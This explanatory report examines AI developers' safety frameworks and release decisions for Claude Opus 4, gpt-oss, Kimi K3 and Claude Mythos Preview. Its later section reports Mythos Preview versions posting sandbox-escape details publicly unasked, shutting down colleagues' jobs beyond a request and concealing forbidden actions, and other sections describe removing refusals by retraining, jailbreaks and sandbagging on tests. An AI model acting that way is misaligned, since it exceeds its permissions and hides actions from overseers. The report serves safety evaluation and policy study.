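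Anthropic did not always meet this standard. Its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason in writing before it answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had missed much. Testing only a version without safety training can also underestimate a model. On one of the virology tasks, the final version of Opus 4 did better than the version trained only to be helpful. OpenAI's framework also covers the possibility that a model deliberately does badly in a test. If testers cannot overcome this, they are supposed to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

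### A benchmark score or an expert's verdict

A company could avoid much of this judgment by setting its threshold as a score on a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Anyone with access to the model could then check the result. The virology questions with images come close to this, since several large developers use them and the expert average of 22.1% is published. But Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts, and Anthropic had still released it under ASL-2. Anthropic evidently did not believe that beating experts on these questions made a model dangerous, but a threshold set at the expert average would have required it to apply stronger safeguards earlier.

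A published score makes it harder for a company to change its mind unnoticed. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. Outsiders could spot the change because the draft had set definite thresholds.

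Experts can weigh evidence that no benchmark covers, such as the remark that Opus 4 seemed qualitatively different. But outsiders cannot repeat the experts' judgment, and the company chooses and pays them. Judgment has also become more important as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it could still rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A sensible compromise would be for a published threshold score to trigger a full investigation and for experts to interpret the findings. If the company decided that crossing the threshold didn't matter, it would explain why in writing.

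### The safeguards on Opus 4

Anthropic's main new safeguard was a set of real-time classifiers that block help with making biological weapons. The company described prohibited uses, permissible uses close to the threat, and clearly harmless uses. It then generated examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

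The classifiers target universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many questions. In the threat model, an attacker needs help with many steps, so a trick that works once is of little use. Slower systems also search past conversations for successful jailbreaks, and Anthropic pays outsiders who report them. The company aims to strengthen the classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks. It can exempt vetted organisations whose legitimate research would otherwise trigger the classifiers.

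In tests with many kinds of plainly harmful requests, Opus 4 gave a harmless response 98.43% of the time without the new safeguards and 98.76% with them. The overall gain was small because the classifiers cover a narrow field, but they blocked every harmful biology answer the model had given. However, these tests used simple requests rather than determined attacks. Outside testers found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had found effective fixes for them.

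The policy requires safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse but sets no pass mark. Anthropic explained that the right mark depends on how well it monitors use and how quickly it can respond. It also warned that a model with public weights might be unable to pass such a test. The same two people judge both a model's abilities and whether its safeguards are good enough.

ASL-3 also requires protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise certain actions. The standard covers theft by criminal gangs and terrorists, but not by states that target Anthropic specifically. It had also excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the month the standard first applied, version 2.2 of the policy extended this exclusion from those insiders to any insider who had, or could request,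 access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called this a minor revision and recorded it in its change log.

### Similar decisions at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google also acted in 2025 before they had proof that a model was dangerous. In June OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more outside testing because its models were approaching the High level in biology. In July it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in that field, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. By December, Bloomberg reported, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could also pose a "high" risk in cybersecurity. Google announced in August that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, set below the actual threshold, for help with weapons of mass destruction. Acting without proof is prudent when the burden of safeguards is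 small compared with the harm from a catastrophe, but these cases do not show what the companies would do if the only adequate safeguard were to withhold the model.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

The policy that governed Opus 4 scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison of twelve frameworks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and weighted four broad areas equally. One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more checked the results for consistency, and the team published its reasons for every score.

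| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve | Best score on each criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The gap between the two scores is widest in governance, even though banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where even the best commitments are weak. No company states how much risk it will accept as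 a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what chance of such harm it would tolerate.

The companies also did badly at looking for dangers they had not already listed. Nine of the twelve scored zero for this, and the others scored at most 10%. An early version of OpenAI's framework had promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that under the later version OpenAI in effect waits for unknown risks to become known before dealing with them. Measures against loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, had a median score of 6%, and the companies mostly described research they hoped to do on them.

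Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores are natural in a young field, and they chose a demanding standard. They measured whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so a company could score well with a threshold that is far too high. Rankings also depend on what is counted. Meta beat Google DeepMind here by 21% to 20%, but the project AI Lab Watch, which looks at wider safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The technology company G42 came third with 24%, and the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write its framework. They disclosed this, but it is a reason to treat that score with some caution.

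They criticized a clause in version 2.2 that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in version 3.0. Under such clauses, the public's protection depends on the least careful leading developer, because its weaker safeguards can permit the others to lower theirs.

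### The frameworks in late 2026

The frameworks have gained some legal force since 2025, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But some of their wording has become less binding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did.

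In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. At that level a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The 2025 version of the framework had no safeguards for this level and called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified some. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent. On 18 August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

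On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections and with the most advanced cybersecurity abilities initially limited to a group of testers. The threshold led OpenAI to tighten its security, restrict access and tell the public what it had found, but it did not lead to a long delay. General release came 27 days after the first warning, while the rules for such a model were under revision.

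## gpt-oss in 2025, a model whose weights cannot be recalled

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. The larger has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end graphics processor, while the smaller needs 16 gigabytes of memory. The safeguards that Anthropic had put on Claude Opus 4 that May would have given little protection here, because classifiers, account bans and fixes for new jailbreaks work only while people use the model through the developer's service. OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as the company could, and tested that version before deciding whether to release the weights.

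### Why open weights need a different test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) trace the benefits and risks of open models to the same features: developers lose control of the models, more people can get them, and users can alter them more freely and run them on their own machines.

Refusal training stays with the weights after release, but it is easy to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gathers the evidence for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo the refusals, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Even well-meant retraining on ordinary data can weaken the refusals. Unskilled users don't need to do this themselves, because a skilled team can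 remove the refusals once and post the modified model for everyone.

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. That measures the model as released, but a determined attacker would use an altered one. Tse and colleagues want testers to look for the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. They also want a lower threshold for counting an ability as dangerous in an open model than in a hosted one. If a hosted model's safeguards stop nine misuse attempts in ten, the same model with open weights and no working safeguards would let through ten times as many. The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be.

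### The attackers OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the High level of the company's Preparedness Framework in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The company had already found that the unaltered model was below High in every category.

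*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a study run inside OpenAI. The team assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build such a model from scratch. In biology, the danger was that the retrained model would help novices create known biological threats. In cybersecurity, the team expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers using AI to automate their operations and attack on a larger scale.

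OpenAI first retrained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. It then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking exercises with a computer terminal. OpenAI used its best internal methods and did not publish the altered weights.

OpenAI compared the results with those of three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and its closed model o3. It had already judged o3 below High, so an altered gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below High too.

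### What the altered model could do

| Biology test | Human benchmark | Altered gpt-oss compared with people | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on making a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
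| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert) | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the altered model did on average about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

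The hacking version improved only slightly. It scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system so many failures would probably attract attention. No model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge.

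OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text in several biology-related training datasets, but this made no visible difference to the model's biological ability. Tse and colleagues still consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences, citing later studies in which models that had never seen hazardous text were much harder to retrain for harm than models whose safeguards were added after training. Halving the text may have been too small a cut to have an effect.

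The comparison with other open models tended to overstate the relative risk of gpt-oss, because the team did not retrain the other models or give them the same tools. The study is less reassuring about the model's maximum ability. The training sets were small and the software around the model was basic, so a patient attacker might reach a higher level of ability than the study found.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

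OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, to criticise its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty protocols and built the test on unpublished protocols. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then concluded that the altered model did not reach High.

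METR's (2025) review covered only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The threat model also left out better-resourced companies, so the study would not cover any extra danger created if a biology start-up retrained the model extensively for legitimate work and published the result.

METR's main unresolved complaint was about the threshold for High. By OpenAI's own measurements, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the one on published protocols. The finding that gpt-oss was below High therefore relied heavily on its weakness at correcting laboratory procedures. METR asked what score would have counted as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not reveal the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered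 them. This is an improvement on the release of GPT-2, for which OpenAI had announced no stopping rule, but outsiders still cannot check whether the company followed its rule.

### Marginal risk in six steps

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues developed a six-step method for assessing it because they thought people arguing about open models were often answering different questions. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left at least one step incomplete. The table applies their steps to the biological risk from gpt-oss.

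| Step | Applied to gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who, with what resources, and how | A skilled team removes the refusals and adds biological training, and novices use the result |
| 2. Establish the existing risk without the open model | Novices already have web search, jailbroken closed models and three strong open models |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | DNA suppliers can screen orders, for example, but the study hardly discusses such defences |
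| 4. Measure the marginal risk | A few points above existing open models on some tests, level with them on others |
| 5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk | The study calls for investment in resilience but does not assess it |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Wide margins of error, limited retraining, and proxy tests instead of real laboratory work |

The OpenAI study is strong on steps 1, 4 and 6 and thin on steps 3 and 5. It measures the model's capabilities much better than it measures what would happen if someone tried to use them. A score a few points higher matters little if suppliers refuse to sell a novice the DNA, but considerably more if they do not check.

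The method can give very different results for different harms. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce. Some of those models ran on an ordinary phone, and nobody could withdraw them.

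Their judgment on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Lambert (2026) revisited the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of critical vulnerabilities in October 2026, when he thought the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Those events are evidence more about AI in general than about open weights, but they are a good reason to redo the 2024 analysis.

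Kapoor and colleagues did not present their method as a complete rule for release. It does not weigh risks against benefits, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### How small steps add up

Measuring only marginal risk invites the risk creep described earlier, and Wallace and colleagues warn that it could carry open models to the High level. Suppose a rule lets each developer raise the risk by a tenth above the current level. After *n* releases, the risk has grown from R₀ to

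Rₙ = R₀ × 1.1ⁿ

Ten releases that each follow the rule multiply the baseline by about 2.6. If five companies each publish two models a year, this takes one year. Open weights also keep the baseline from falling, because a downloadable model cannot be withdrawn like a hosted one and remains part of every later comparison.

The baseline changed during the gpt-oss review. OpenAI at first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that gpt-oss no longer stood out. This marginal reasoning is sound, since a release adds less when Kimi K2 is already available. But it also means that other companies' releases made OpenAI's easier to justify.

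The proposed remedy is a fixed baseline. OpenAI's first test used one, because its framework defines High capability in biology by comparison with the tools of 2021. A model had to fall below that threshold regardless of what rivals had published. Of OpenAI's two tests, only this one can stop small steps from accumulating. The secrecy about the biology threshold is therefore more serious, because outsiders cannot tell whether it stays fixed.

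Once another developer's downloadable model has passed a fixed ceiling, withholding an equally capable model prevents little misuse and denies people its benefits. That is a reason to raise the ceiling, but Tse and colleagues offer a better one, that society has become more resilient. They argue that an ability too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable once people have patched their systems or DNA suppliers screen every order. A rival's release improves neither defence, so it should not by itself raise the ceiling.

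Their own framework still has part of the problem. It has fixed red lines that suspend a release, but it sets the amount of testing by comparing a model with the best closed models, and a model well below that frontier needs only simplified evaluation. As the frontier advances, a model could qualify for simplified evaluation while being more dangerous than any model that existed a year earlier.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

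Until April 2026, Meta's framework took marginal reasoning to its limit by placing a model in the strictest category only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. One defence of this test is that Meta would prevent no attack by withholding its model if an attacker could already do the same thing with another, so the test reserves the most drastic measures for cases in which they would make a difference.

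But once any developer has released a model that enables the attack, the test stops working, because no later model can uniquely enable it. A later model could still bring the attack within reach of many more people by being cheaper, more reliable or simpler to run. The test also requires a developer to know what every rival model can do after hostile retraining, and OpenAI did not have the capacity to find this out for even three.

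Meta's new wording, "substantially contribute", fixes this fault, because two models can both contribute substantially to the same attack. But it is vaguer than the old wording, under which people could argue from evidence about whether another model could do the same job. Nobody can test whether a contribution is substantial without a number or a worked example to define the term.

### Kimi K3 and open weights in late 2026

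Open models have become much more capable since gpt-oss. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best of them matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A long simulated attack also cost less with open models, at $46 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models in the comparison. The institute treats the gap in ability as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

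The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government testing institutes published a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for turning known browser flaws into working attacks | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
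| Cases (of 41) in which the model gained full control | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best closed models and clearly ahead of the best earlier open model, so its assessment depends on which it is compared with. It completed the whole simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, even before anyone could download and alter it.

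Moonshot then published the weights. Its *Kimi K3* page describes the purpose as "making frontier intelligence openly available" for research and deployment. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the model scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks. The gap in hacking was larger, which shows why general benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests of a specific threat. Moonshot planned to release the weights only 11 days after the hosted launch, and the government results appeared four days before the planned release, which left little time for anyone to act on them.

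Other developers have moved more gradually. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then opened it more widely as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, so it is not independent. *Beyond the Binary*, a policy report from February 2026, also proposes releasing weights in tiers, with each decision depending on demonstrated safety.

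The American company Thinking Machines followed a method close to OpenAI's for its open model Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, checks by four outside organisations and a version retrained to comply with harmful requests. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It also asked whether the model would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, which comparing top scores would not show. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing. But Thinking Machines has yet to decide what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next or stop it, and has promised a more detailed framework.

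### What openness gives defenders and researchers

A hospital or a power company can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, and no supplier can change or retire the model during an emergency. Defenders can also adapt an open model. The winning team in a US government contest for finding and repairing software flaws retrained a model for the job, and OpenAI later turned gpt-oss into classifiers that others can use as safeguards. Few of these users could build a comparable model themselves. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million in 2024 prices. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that withholding weights may delay such defenders longer than it delays well-funded attackers, who have other routes to a similar model.

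Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside and to repeat one another's experiments after a company has retired the hosted version. Much of what they know about how easily a model's refusals can be removed, including the case for tests like OpenAI's, comes from work on open models. Some research, such as tracing a bias to its source, also requires the training data, which developers of open models often keep private.

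Attackers get the same privacy, permanence and freedom to adapt the model. The UK institute uses open weights in its own safety research but warns that publishing the weights of a highly capable hacking model creates an irreversible risk. Defenders also have to install each fix on every vulnerable system, because an attacker can exploit any one they miss.

One compromise is a service that lets customers retrain a model on the developer's computers. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, argues that it offers most of the benefits of openness while still letting the company monitor use and cut off access. This may be enough for a security team that wants a specialised model, but it does not help a hospital that cannot send its data outside, or a researcher who needs the same model to be available in five years.

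## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, withheld for its hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had trained, but did not release it to the public. The model could find unknown security flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic's safety framework did not require the company to withhold it. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their products before other developers had similar models. Anthropic could still withdraw the model, unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss.

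### From internal use to limited release

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. The company had previously let staff use new models as soon as routine tests suggested they were ready. This time, according to the model's system card, it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Only a small group had access while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments. In one, the team replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and watched what the model did. In another, security specialists pressed the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and Anthropic gave staff access to an early version on 24 February.

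The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one test, the model was instructed to break out of an isolated computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked it to end one evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job that other staff were running. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions took an action they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it.

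Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. The 24-hour limit had encouraged the team to look for the most obvious failures. The problems arose mostly in long working sessions, which are hard to imitate in a test, and were so rare that only a large number of sessions would reveal them.

Withholding a model from the public does not prevent harm that starts inside the company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from Mythos Preview's own actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that this standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models. But it considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, and withheld it mainly because of what other people might do with it.

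### The threat model

To break into a computer through its software, an attacker needs a flaw, called a vulnerability, and an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the owner did not allow. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's makers do not know about and so have not fixed. Anthropic feared that releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would let many more people find large numbers of zero-days and build exploits for them at low cost.

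*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. The Anthropic team put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a working demonstration. The team ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and asked a final copy to discard trivial findings.

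About 1,000 runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines over the internet. Users needed little skill to get an exploit from the model. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening for a way to take control of a program remotely, and found a complete exploit in the morning. The model could also build exploits for flaws that already had a fix, and attackers can use these against anyone who is slow to install the fix.

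Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They gave the example of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. Attackers did use fuzzers, but defenders now run them routinely on important open-source software. They warned that attackers might gain more during the transition if developers released the new models carelessly. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, which would last only until someone else offered a comparable model.

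### The evidence on hacking

The clearest comparison is with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, which had found flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, then fixed them. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more attempts.

Anthropic then made this into a standard test of 250 attempts. The model receives a set of known crashes, picks one that looks useful, and must exploit it to copy a secret file. The test leaves out some of the protections that surround this code in a real browser, so a success is not a full attack on a Firefox user. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, but Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed them. Overall, it could exploit four different bugs, while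 Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* provides independent evidence from hacking exercises and a simulated attack on a company network.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Turn known flaws into exploits | 181 successes | 2 for Opus 4.6 |
| Open-source programs, about 7,000 starting points | Cause the most serious crash possible | Full control of 10 programs | None for Opus 4.6 |
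| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | Reproduce a known flaw from a short description | 83% | 67% for Opus 4.6 |
| Cybench, 35 exercises | Solve hacking-competition problems | 100%, with ten attempts at each | Too easy to separate the newest models |
| AI Security Institute, expert exercises | Break into a target and retrieve hidden text | 73% | No model completed any before April 2025 |
| AI Security Institute, network attack | Take over a company network in 32 steps | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | 16 steps on average for Opus 4.6 |

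The results on Firefox and the ten programs are the most relevant to the threat model because they measure exploit-building, which Opus 4.6 could hardly do. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name this ability as one of Anthropic's primary reasons for the limited release. They were most worried that the model could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack. The CyberGym gap is smaller than it looks because Opus 4.6's score was revised to 74%, the figure used in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

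The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, partly because the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The April version failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system. In May, the institute tested a newer version that completed the simulated company network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

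The institute had already shortened its estimate of how long such abilities took to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack. By late July anyone could download Kimi K3, which was still well behind but had also completed the attack once, so on this measure defenders had a head start of months over open models.

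### A decision the policy did not require

Anthropic explains in a footnote to the system card that the decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the day staff began to use the model. A minor revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), followed on 2 April, five days before the announcement.

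Under version 2.2, which governed Opus 4, the release decision depended on whether a model had reached a threshold. Version 3 still requires Anthropic to address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it emphasises an overall judgement of risk. The company regularly publishes a Risk Report on all its current models, in which it weighs their abilities, the threat models and the safeguards together. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publicly explain how the new model changes the analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. The term "AI Safety Level" now refers only to sets of safeguards.

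Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview for four dangers under the policy, namely known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, harmful actions by the model itself, and the automation of research. It judged that the catastrophic risk from each remained low. The four did not include hacking, and Anterola and colleagues had found no threshold for cyberattacks in the February version of the policy. Apparently Anthropic could have released the model generally, with its usual safeguards against weapons misuse, without breaking any written commitment.

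A critic can fairly object that no written rule governed the most important release decision Anthropic had made. Anthropic had two of the six parts of a usable criterion: a detailed threat model and tests that matched the steps in it. But it had not fixed a threshold beforehand, and its account of the decision does not include who made it or what would have permitted a general release. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for such a model and that it would release one publicly once it had "far stronger" ones, but it did not specify how strong. Without a written rule, a company that withheld one model could release the next, and nobody outside could show that it had broken a promise.

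The main argument for judgement is that rules cover only the dangers their writers foresaw. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack, and the ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A month earlier, the company had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so a threshold for exploit-building written that winter would have been mostly guesswork. Judgement also led to a stricter outcome than the policy required.

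*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewriting of the policy, gives a broader defence. It argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but that the company was responsible for how easily readers got the impression that it was binding itself to pause alone if necessary. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It also noted that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

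These arguments explain why Anthropic had no rule for hacking in April, but they are less persuasive as reasons not to add one later. By then Anthropic had a test on which two successive models had scored 2 and 181, and it could have set a threshold between those scores for later models. It also revises its policy often enough to add such a rule, since its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

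Applying a written threshold also requires judgement. The policy's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers models that "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic conceded in the system card that, read very literally, this already describes Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make such teams more productive. It said that this was not the danger it had meant and that it would probably reword the threshold. A trial gave some support to this interpretation, which Anthropic made after seeing the results. No participant using the model produced a plan for a catastrophic attack without critical shortcomings, while experts could consistently devise largely feasible ones.

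### What happens when a model passes every test

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. Mythos Preview saturated nearly all of Anthropic's hacking exercises. Saturation is a particular problem for rule-out tests, because if a model passes every task, testers can't tell how far its ability extends beyond the hardest ones.

The difficulty was greatest in AI research, where the policy's threshold is a model that can compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic had a set of research tasks for ruling this out. One task is to speed up a piece of code, and a 300-fold speedup corresponds to about 40 hours of human work. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that a model was below the threshold, and had to rely on trends and the opinions of its staff.

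Anthropic measured the trend by combining scores from hundreds of benchmarks into a single index and comparing the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where Anthropic put the dividing line. Most of that range is above 2, but this does not mean that the model had crossed the threshold, which concerns only acceleration caused by AI. The index is also very uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough for a model this capable. The conclusion therefore depended on Anthropic's explanation of the acceleration. The company interviewed the people responsible for the advances and attributed the advances to human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public.

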